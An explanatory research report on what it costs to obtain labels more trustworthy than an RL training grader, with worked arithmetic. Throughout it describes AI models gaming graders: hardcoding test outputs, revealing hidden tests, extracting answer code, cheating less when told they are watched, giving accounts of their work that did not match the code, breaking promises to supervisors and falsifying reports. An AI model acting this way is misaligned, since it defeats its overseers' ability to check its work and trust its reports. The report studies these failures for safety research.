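# The cost of obtaining outcome labels stronger than the training grader for open-ended tasks

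## Why training needs labels better than its own grader

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the model so that behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. AI developers use it to train agents, which are language models that write files, run programs and look things up over many steps until they finish a job. Every attempt needs a score, but for most open-ended jobs the only scoring methods practical to run that often are sometimes wrong. To correct or even count the errors, a developer needs more trustworthy judgments from another source on at least some of the attempts. Getting these judgments takes money, expert time or months of waiting, and for some jobs it is unclear whether anyone can get them at all.

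### From a score to a changed agent

An episode is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. The training grader produces the score used as reward. It can be a test suite, another model or a person. The intended outcome is what the designers want the agent to bring about, whether or not the grader detects it.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to build a small database, a program that stores tables of data and answers queries about them. The developer writes some tests, lets the agent see them, and sets the reward R at 1 if the finished program passes them all and at 0 if it does not. The agent makes eight attempts. For each one, a simple version of the training algorithm changes the model's parameters θ (the numbers that fix its behaviour) according to the rule

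change in θ ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log p(actions)

p(actions) is the probability the model gave to the actions it took, and b is the average reward over the eight attempts. ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, which points in the direction that makes those actions more probable. If six attempts pass, b is 0.75. Each passing attempt then has a weight of +0.25, which makes its actions more probable, and each failing attempt has a weight of −0.75, which makes its actions less probable.

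The rule uses no other information about what the agent achieved. If two of the six passing programs work only on the tests' own inputs, they still get the same +0.25 as the four correct ones. If one of the two failures is a working database that fails only because it prints a trailing space after its answers, training pushes the agent away from that program, with three times the weight it gives each passing program.

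*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that most measures developers use in training are proxies of this sort, such as passing tests for working code and user ratings for helpful conversation. In one case, OpenAI built a reward model (a model that serves as the grader) to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable outputs that did not, though nobody at OpenAI had asked for goblins, and several successive models became fixated on these creatures.

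### A task with tests and a task without

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents thirty programming tasks, one of which is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check each feature separately: SELECT (which picks out columns), JOIN (which combines two tables), GROUP BY (which gathers rows into groups) and HAVING (which filters the groups). A second, hidden suite combines these features in single queries, as someone using the database would. It adds no new requirements, because the task description already requires the features to work together.

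One finished database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, with no shared record of the tables and columns. The database failed on a query that joined employees to departments, grouped the result by a joined column and filtered it with HAVING, because the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had brought in. Reward hacking means scoring well with the grader without achieving the intended outcome, and this database is an example even though Zhao and colleagues saw nothing deliberate in it.

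Suppose a research group asks an agent to plan a six-month project, including which experiments to run and in what order, how to divide the budget, and what result would justify stopping early. The task has no tests, so the training grader has to be a person or a model that reads the plan and scores it, perhaps within minutes. A confident tone and a familiar structure may raise the score. The plan is meant to lead to a project that finds something out, but nobody can see whether it does until the six months have passed. Even then the evidence is noisy, because a good plan can fail through bad luck and good staff can rescue a poor one.

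*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, locates much of the danger of imperfect grading in work that is hard to check, such as research and strategy. It argues that an AI that cares about performing well in training will try only where somebody can check the result, so its output on such work may look excellent but be bad. The author admits that the essay is speculative and allows that an AI may produce weak plans simply because it had too little feedback on such work to learn to do it well.

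### What the score leaves open

Two agents can build identical databases for different reasons. One wants a database that works, while the other is reward-seeking, which means that the grader's reward itself motivates it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments to measure this tendency and distinguishes it from reward hacking. An agent can hack out of habit, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker can also do honest work as long as honest work is rewarded. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of motive. For example, one game-playing agent was trained with the coin always on the right, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

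The eight attempts at the database fall into four cells.

| | Intended outcome achieved | Intended outcome not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | The database answers simple and combined queries (4 attempts) | The database passes the visible tests and breaks on other queries (2 attempts) |
| **Grader fails** | The database is sound, but the tests do not accept its trailing space (1 attempt) | The database crashes on a simple SELECT (1 attempt) |

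On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the reward and the intended outcome agree. If they agree for every option open to the agent, two equally skilled agents, one seeking the reward and the other the outcome, will do the same thing. An observer should find that behavior equally probable under either motive. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the observer has no reason to change opinion, however many such episodes accumulate. Training doesn't move the parameters from one motive towards the other either, because both agents receive the same rewards.

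The two motives lead to different behavior in the off-diagonal cells. An agent that wants the reward will aim for the top right cell whenever that is the easier way to pass. An agent that wants a working database will avoid that cell, and will accept the bottom left one if writing a sound program means getting a low score. Højmark and colleagues give a simple example. A user asked a model still in training for a random odd number, stray text implied that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Without the stray text, an odd number would have satisfied both motives.

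A single off-diagonal episode proves little about the agent's motive, though. An agent that wants a working database but lacks the skill to build one will also land in the top right cell. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare among the failures they inspected, while failures to make features work together were common. We can therefore tell the motives apart only by looking at many such episodes, or at ones where the agent could plainly have done otherwise.

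The argument about the diagonal also has an exception. An agent that could cheat butoesn't, and fails honestly, ends up in the bottom right cell, and its restraint is evidence against reward-seeking. But an observer can recognize that evidence only by knowing that the cheat was available, that it would have passed and that it would have been wrong. The grader's score cannot provide that knowledge, because the grader would have passed the cheat.

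The grader determines each attempt's row in the table but not its column. It recorded six passes and two failures across the eight attempts, and it would have done so whether none or all of the six passing databases were hollow. Running the same tests again would only reproduce the rows. To fill in the columns, a developer needs strong labels, which are verdicts that are harder to game than the grader's and more reliable where the grader errs. With a correct strong label on each attempt, the developer would find three decorrelated episodes, in which the reward doesn't match the intended outcome, and so a disagreement rate of three in eight. Recomputing the rewards from those labels would reverse the direction of all three mistaken updates.

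Zhao and colleagues report a case in which programs were selected without a label stronger than the grader. A search program called AIDE repeatedly prompted an agent to write a compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions for a processor, and favoured the candidates that scored best on the visible tests. One early candidate was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate recognised the visible test programs and looked up their expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. AIDE selected this candidate, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. AIDE only chooses among programs and doesn't change the agent's parameters, but reinforcement learning on the same score would train the agent to favour programs that do best on the visible tests.

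### The problem as stated in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described this difficulty years before today's kind of agents existed. It sorted machine learning accidents by where the design goes wrong. In reward hacking, the designer writes down an objective that has an easy solution contrary to its spirit. In the problem the paper calls scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but the evaluation is too expensive to do often.

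"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The true objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has time to do that for every training episode, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Such a check can reward the wrong behavior, because a robot that sweeps the mess under a rug would pass it but fail the thorough inspection.

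Amodei and colleagues framed this as a research problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on its reward over all of them. The labelled episodes may be chosen at random or, in the variant they found most interesting, the agent may request the reward on the episodes it would learn most from. Training on only the labelled episodes is possible, but learning would generally be very slow. The aim was to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label, partly by discovering which easily obtained signals predict the true reward and when they stop doing so.

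The set-up assumes that somebody can evaluate the true objective, given enough time or money. For the cleaning robot, this takes an afternoon of someone's attention, and for the small database perhaps not much more. The research plan fits the assumption badly. In an afternoon, an expert can give an opinion that is probably better than the grader's mark but may still be wrong, and the real result comes half a year later. Open-ended tasks therefore raise the question of whether a trustworthy evaluation can be obtained, as well as how to ration expensive ones.

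### Longer tasks and routine cheating

Amodei and colleagues thought that reward hacking might not arise in the simple systems of 2016, or that designers could correct it as they went along, but they expected it to become more severe with agents that act over longer timescales. Such agents now exist. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the change with figures from METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests AI models and measures a programming task by how long it takes a human. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, o1 40 minutes at the end of 2024, and GPT-5 3 hours in August 2025.

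METR (2026) estimated the task length at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time, and the result depends on how cheating is labelled. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had run in the same software. On one task it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. All three calculations start from the same attempts, and METR regards none of the estimates as robust.

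Sol is one of several examples. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had already described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked. Rogero collects later cases, including Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to cheat in roughly 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often, because the studies Rogero compares have conflicting results.

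Some of the newest models cheat much less, at least on tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its November 2026 reports, the share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These results alone don't show that the best developers have nearly solved the problem.

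But a low rate of detected cheating is compatible with either motive if the agent can tell when somebody is checking. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work very tentative; it took a couple of days and covered one scenario. When graders marked some of Fable 5.2's other runs as cheating, peralice at first took the marks for false alarms because the model's account of its solution was reassuring, but then looked more closely and found that the account did not match the code. METR similarly worries that if Sol's successors show far fewer signs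 of misbehaviour, the reason may be that they have learned to evade detection.

### Where a stronger verdict could come from

For the database, the developer can keep some tests hidden from the agent and run them on the finished program. If the developer can also write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must satisfy, a computer can check a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it on every input it covers. For either task, somebody can put the database into service or carry out the research plan, then wait and record the real outcome. An expert can spend hours reviewing the code or the plan, where the grader spent seconds or minutes. Other AI systems can also help the person judging the work, for example by debating its flaws with each other. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, explained the reason for such help in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: AI progress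 lets models do harder and harder tasks without making people able to reliably evaluate harder ones.

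## What makes a label stronger than the grader

To correct the mistaken scores in the database example, a developer needs labels that are right on the attempts the grader misjudged. High average accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose the grader is wrong on 100 of 1,000 episodes and the labels are wrong on only 50. If all 50 are among the grader's 100, the labels will leave half of the grader's errors uncorrected.

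### How many errors the two share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two AI checkers that judge the same false claims. The same formula works for a grader and a label. Write g for the disagreement rate, the share of episodes the grader gets wrong, and e for the label error rate. The share that both get wrong is

both wrong = g × e + ρ × √(g(1 − g)) × √(e(1 − e))

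Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if they are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same episodes. The share of episodes on which both errors occur cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. With rates of 10% and 5%, both errors occur on 0.5% of episodes if they are independent and on 5% if they overlap fully.

For 1,000 episodes, 100 of which the grader gets wrong, three possible labels compare as follows.

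| Label | Errors the label makes | Errors it shares with the grader | Grader's errors it exposes | Correct verdicts it overturns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 500 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| A label with the grader's blind spots | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A label with independent errors | 50 | 5 | 95 | 45 |

The coin toss exposes as many errors as the label with the grader's blind spots, because any verdict that is sometimes right is an improvement where the grader is wrong. But the coin is still useless, because it overturns nine correct verdicts for every error it exposes. The number of errors a label exposes, minus the number of correct verdicts it overturns, always equals the grader's errors minus the label's own. So a label is right in most of its disagreements with the grader only if it is more accurate overall. The number of the grader's errors it exposes depends on both its accuracy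 and ρ.

The last two labels each leave 50 errors if the developer uses them in place of the grader, but the errors of the label with the grader's blind spots are more harmful. They are all on episodes that the grader also misjudged, so an agent trained on the grader may have learned to produce more such episodes. Only 5 of the independent label's errors are on episodes the grader misjudged.

### What training does to a label's accuracy

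These counts assume a fixed set of episodes, but training changes which episodes the agent produces. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the reward with the verdict of a more trusted judge for models that handle both images and text. Under several reward designs, the gains in reward came disproportionately from outputs that this judge rejected.

A grader can be fairly accurate and still lead to over-optimisation, in which its score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) explains part of the problem with a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal spread, an attempt that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in quality, and the other point is noise. Optimising an agent for the highest scores therefore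 selects for noise as well as quality.

The same thing can happen to a strong label once it becomes the reward. Suppose it wrongly passes one kind of broken database, which appears in 1 in 200 attempts. Those attempts get full reward, so training makes them more common, and the label's error rate rises even though the label hasn't changed.

Whether a label is strong depends on the particular grader, agent and set of tasks. The label must be wrong less often than the grader overall, and right on most of the episodes where the grader is wrong. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the second condition means that the label doesn't share most of the grader's errors. If the developer plans to train on the label, both conditions must still hold after the agent has learned to score well on it.

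### A sibling model, extra tests and an expert with a summary

Labels from a second language model in the same family as the grader are cheap, but they are likely to share some of the grader's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors. A model used as a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

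Switching to another company's model only partly avoids shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with probes, which are small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to choose by family.

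Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models that judged work against a rubric, a list of written criteria. General language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training, unstated conventions in the rubrics or something else.

Some evidence suggests, however, that a second model can expose many errors in the checking of agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers and found that their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. One model, for example, treated optional conditions as requirements. This low overlap does not prove that the models err independently. If two checkers each erred independently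 on a fifth of the items, both would be wrong on only about 11% of the items that at least one got wrong.

A larger set of hidden tests of the same kind can be a strong label against memorised answers but a weak one against features that do not work together. The database in Zhao and colleagues' experiment passed every visible test but failed when a query combined features. It would also have passed ten times as many tests of single features, because none of them would have covered combinations. More tests do help against errors that come from having too few examples. The compiler that looked up expected outputs in a table would have failed on almost any new program, however similar to the old ones.

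When an expert reads only the agent's summary of its work, the agent chooses what the expert sees, so the label is less independent than it seems, even though the expert's knowledge comes from elsewhere. Alex Mallen, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on the risks of AIs that try to perform well in training, notes that current AIs try to look good in easily checked ways while playing down problems. An agent that has planned a research project could leave out the experiment most likely to refute its idea, and even an excellent reviewer would have no reason to object to what remained. If the reviewer's verdict became the reward, training would favour whatever omissions raised it. The expert could give a much stronger label after opening the agent's files and rerunning part of its analysis, because a label's strength depends on the whole procedure, including what the checker can see, and not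 only on the checker.

### Three criteria from the Qwen team

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) proposes a broader set of three criteria for judging a verifier, meaning anything that checks an agent's work. A verifier is scalable if developers can produce its verdicts cheaply enough for training. It is faithful to the extent that its verdicts reflect the user's real intent. It is robust if its verdicts stay faithful across varied and hostile inputs, and as the agent being trained grows more capable.

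According to the Qwen team, most existing approaches have only two of these qualities.

| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (short programs that check parts of the code) | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Language-model judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger agent learns to exploit them |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Faithfulness and robustness correspond roughly to the conditions for a strong label. Scalability limits how many verdicts a developer can afford, a difficulty that Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight, but it does not affect how trustworthy each verdict is.

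The table summarises the team's experience rather than measurements, and some of its entries are generous. The Qwen team found agents that tampered with tests or retrieved existing solutions, and had to add monitoring of their behaviour. Shared errors limit the faithfulness of language-model judges, and expert review is robust only if the expert can examine more than what the agent presents. The two-out-of-three claim is best read as a warning about what each approach usually lacks.

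The Qwen team's central claim is that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the agent improves. Every verifier is a proxy for what people want, and training widens the gap between the two, so no fixed reward can keep working. Each rebuild would give developers stronger labels, which would then become the new reward.

### The regress argument

Such a succession could keep improving the agent's work without ever settling why the agent does it. The argument for this runs as follows.

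1. Once a developer trains an agent on a label, that label is the reward, or part of it.
2. The reward can favour one motive over another only if the two motives lead to different scores.
3. An agent that wants the approval of whatever process scores it will try to satisfy the new label just as it tried to satisfy the old grader.
4. Where the new label is right, satisfying it means achieving the intended outcome, so this agent scores as well as an equally skilled one that wants the outcome itself. Where the new label is wrong, it scores at least as well.
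5. Therefore a stronger label cannot by itself separate an agent that wants the intended outcome from one that wants the approval of the best available checker.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, come close to this argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), the full paper on their reward-seeking experiments. They start from the usual remedy for an agent that has learned the wrong goal, which is to add training examples where that goal conflicts with the right one. For the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right, the designers could put some coins on the left. This works because "run right" is a fixed goal, whereas what earns approval changes with whoever or whatever does the scoring. If an agent that seeks approval correctly anticipates a new grader's preferences, it still receives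 high reward, so training can't penalise its motive.

The argument depends on the agent knowing what is scoring it. An agent that still expects the old database tests will write separate features that do not work together. It will then score low on a new label that checks combined queries, and training will change it, but perhaps only by changing its belief about which queries count. Højmark and colleagues worry about this because an agent with new beliefs but the same preferences may behave no better in situations unlike those in training.

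This conclusion does not show that training produces approval-seeking agents, only that the reward cannot rule them out. The model's motives may instead depend on what it learned before reinforcement learning and on which motives are easier to learn. Mallen suggests first training the model on documents that make the desired motives prominent, but expects the effect to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning.

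The argument also doesn't depend on the label having errors. With a perfect label, both agents would do the intended thing on every graded episode. As Højmark and colleagues point out in their shorter account, the agents could still differ where nobody grades the work or where the grader can no longer affect the agent.

### What a stronger label still achieves

One argument is that a stronger label removes the weaker grader's particular errors, whatever the agent's motive. For example, if combined database queries count towards the reward, an agent has no reason to neglect them, whether it is trying to build a working database or to win approval. Even a few trustworthy answers can have this effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) substantially reduced reward hacking by giving the grading model the correct answer in just 1% of cases.

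The regress argument does not refute this reply. A developer who wants better databases has reason to buy better labels, even if the labels are not evidence about motive. But the remaining errors may be harder to find, because the agent now has an incentive to pass a stricter check in ways that the check cannot detect.

Another reply is that developers need not train on every label they obtain. They can keep a set of hidden tests out of the reward and run them only on finished databases. Training then gives the agent no direct reward for exploiting flaws in these tests, so developers can use them to estimate how often the grader is wrong. The estimate will still miss errors that the hidden tests share with the grader.

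Keeping labels out of the reward stops training from optimising for them directly, but this protection is easy to lose. If developers train ten agents and release the one that does best on the hidden tests, they have still selected for those tests. Mallen describes a more worrying version, in which developers repeatedly remove whatever misbehaviour they observe. This can favour an AI that hacks the reward during training but looks well behaved on inspection. Even without such selection, these labels measure what the agent does and give only indirect evidence of why.

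Mallen recommends improving the reward even though this may not change the AI's motive, because an AI trying to score well would then pursue something closer to what people want. He proposes doing this especially late in training and in work that matters for safety, such as research and strategy. An AI that already cares about performing well should need little data to adjust, because it mainly has to learn what its grader now rewards and can then work out how to provide it. If it trusts what developers tell it about the reward, a description in the prompt might be enough.

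Mallen thus describes much the same mechanism as Højmark and colleagues, in which training changes a model's beliefs about the reward but not its motive. Mallen sees a way to get more useful work from an AI whose motives developers have failed to fix, while Højmark and colleagues see a reason to doubt that training against bad behaviour will make a model trustworthy, and both can be right. For the six-month research plan, a reviewer who checks the proposed experiments closely may well get a better plan than one who rewards a confident tone. But an approval-seeking agent would still have no reason to take care over the parts it expects nobody to check.

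### Training on correct outcomes that increased hacking

In practice, training acts on everything the model writes, which can include its reasoning as well as its final answer. Training may therefore distinguish between two agents with the same scores, contrary to a premise of the regress argument. A label that covers only the outcome does not measure the reasoning.

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether this matters. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write special code for the wrong case, and the researchers counted any such special-casing as a hack.

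The researchers first generated solutions under an instruction that encouraged the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing. The model hacked in 28% of its answers. They discarded the hacks and chose an honest solution from up to ten attempts at each problem. Another language model sorted the answers first, and the researchers inspected the remaining data by hand and found two or three hacks it had missed. They then trained the model on the 146 remaining honest answers, with the hack-encouraging instruction removed from the prompt.

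The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same honest answers made the model hack less. The outcome labels were the same in both cases, so the difference came from pairing a neutral prompt with answers written under a different prompt.

The reasoning in those answers is a likely explanation. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, then wrote a correct program. Training on that answer rewarded the correct program but also taught the model to think about working around tests without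 being asked.

The effect varied between models. Training on the same data raised the hacking rate of GPT-4o but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started high. Still, for every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. A run trained on the programs without the reasoning would test the proposed explanation more directly, but the post doesn't include one. The researchers observed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

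The experiment also used fine-tuning on selected answers rather than reinforcement learning with a live grader. It still shows that correct verdicts on every training example do not guarantee that a model will learn to produce correct outcomes. A developer could also label the reasoning. Mallen values evidence from reasoning because its errors may differ from those of an outcome check, but warns that training against it can make the visible reasoning uninformative.

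### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

If outcome labels cannot reveal an agent's motive, a researcher can try to change the agent's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark and colleagues developed this method. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

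They made two copies of each model. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded a harmless feature of programming style, such as a compact way of building lists, while users preferred the alternative. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader favours it and users do not − rate when users favour it and the grader does not

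A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero. A positive gap means that its behaviour follows the grader more than the users. The conflict between the two parties is essential because documents about only one party can change a model's behaviour without changing whom it is trying to please. In early trials with such documents, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

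To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model did and the extra training was too weak to reverse it.

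The researchers then examined four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which each copy broke its promise.

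| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copy of the late model that broke its promise in 9% of runs would look honest to anyone who hadn't seen the other copy, which had the same training history up to the invented documents but broke its promise in most runs. The regress argument assumes a similar agent, one whose good behaviour depends on what it thinks its scorer wants. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report.

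Training that rewards hacking appears to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research had separately trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on the list-building feature rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than that one way of cheating. The result also gives developers a reason to fix a grader's errors early, before the agent has had much practice exploiting them.

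The evidence of a rise during training is limited to one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The researchers had to refine their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero in a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. More capable models may also recognize the beliefs as planted. Because the grader gap describes a model rather than a single episode, a developer can use it as a warning that good scores may depend on the grader, but not to identify which of the finished databases work.

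## How to count the cost of a label

To find out which finished databases work, a developer has to get labels for individual episodes. The price of one label is fairly easy to work out, but it is a poor guide to the label's value because most labels only confirm the grader's verdict.

### The parts of the cost

The money a developer spends on each usable label is roughly

cost per usable label = (F/n + h × w × r + k) / u

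F is the fixed cost of writing tests, a specification or a rubric, and n is the number of episodes that share that cost. For each episode, r reviewers each spend h hours at an hourly wage of w, and k is the cost of computing. The last term, u, is the share of reviewed episodes that get a usable label.

Fixed costs can be large. According to *AgentSynth* (2025), TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 workplace tasks for agents, took 3,000 hours to build, or about 17 hours per task. That adds 17 hours to each label if an agent attempts each task once, but only about a minute if it attempts each task 1,000 times. A good automatic checker also takes time to build. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that took an expert three weeks and 32 experiments.

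*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete figures for the time spent per label. The team labelled 1,128 runs of agents operating computers and phones. Three annotators judged each run separately, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours, including a later recheck of hard cases, or 43 minutes per run. The team discarded 109 runs because of quality problems, so each usable label took 47 minutes.

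Computing costs that hardly matter in an audit can become prohibitive in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of an AI judge that searches the web before grading, using a fee of 3.5 cents per search. A thousand labels would cost $35 in search fees, but 300 training steps with 32,768 outputs each would cost $344,064. The paper's own reward pipeline, which uses interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), cost about $3,818 for the same number of steps.

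The formula leaves out delay and coverage. Recording the result of the six-month research project may cost almost nothing, but by then the developer has probably retrained the agent that planned it. Coverage is the share of tasks for which a source can supply a label at all. Hidden tests may be cheap for databases, but they can't label the research plan.

It also leaves out the label error rate. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that automatically rewrote an AI's instructions for legal compliance review. Human reviewers had labelled the contract clauses, but the software that loaded their labels flipped some of them. The system deleted correct compliance rules to agree with one corrupted label.

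### One thousand random episodes

Suppose a developer picks 1,000 training episodes at random and pays $150 to label each one, enough for 90 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. The labels cost $150,000 in total. The grader is wrong on 2% of episodes and the reviewer on 5%, and their errors are independent.

The grader has misjudged 20 episodes. The reviewer gets 19 of these right, and so disagrees with the grader, but misses the other one. The grader was right about the remaining 980, but the reviewer is wrong about 49 of them and disagrees there too. The developer now has 68 flagged episodes, and only 19 of them, or 28%, are true disagreements, meaning episodes that the grader really got wrong. With g for the disagreement rate and e for the label error rate,

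share of flagged episodes that are real = g(1 − e) / [g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e]

Most of the flags are false alarms because this reviewer errs more often than the grader. The $150 verdict is therefore not a strong label here, even though the reviewer catches 95% of the grader's errors. Replacing the grader's scores with the reviewer's would raise the number of wrong rewards from 20 to 50.

To filter out false alarms, a second, independent reviewer with the same error rate can check the 68 flagged episodes for another $10,200. This reviewer confirms about 18 of the 19 true disagreements and wrongly confirms 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms. The total cost is then $160,200, or roughly $8,900 per confirmed true disagreement, about 59 times the price of a label.

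The two reviews together make a strong label. If the developer overrules the grader only when both reviewers disagree with it, about 4 or 5 verdicts in 1,000 will be wrong, compared with 20 for the grader alone.

About 87% of the money went to episodes where the first reviewer agreed with the grader. Those labels show that the grader is usually right, but they don't supply the examples needed to correct it. A developer who wants only to estimate the disagreement rate can label a random sample and correct statistically for label errors.

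### Changing the inputs

The table repeats the calculation for other rates, still with 1,000 episodes and $150 per label.

| Disagreement rate | Label error rate | Flagged by the first reviewer | Confirmed by the second | Cost per true disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 190 true, 40 false | 180.5 true, 2.0 false | $1,000 |
| 2% | 5% | 19 true, 49 false | 18.1 true, 2.5 false | $8,900 |
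| 0.2% | 5% | 1.9 true, 49.9 false | 1.8 true, 2.5 false | $87,000 |
| 2% | 1% | 19.8 true, 9.8 false | 19.6 true, 0.1 false | $7,900 |
| 2% | 20% | 16 true, 196 false | 12.8 true, 39.2 false | $14,200 |

The disagreement rate has the largest effect on cost. Each time it falls by a factor of ten, finding a true disagreement costs roughly ten times as much, so a grader's remaining errors become more expensive to find as the grader improves. The rate can also vary widely between sets of tasks. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, 2026) ran the same four models on two existing tests of reward hacking. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one and on at most 2% in the other.

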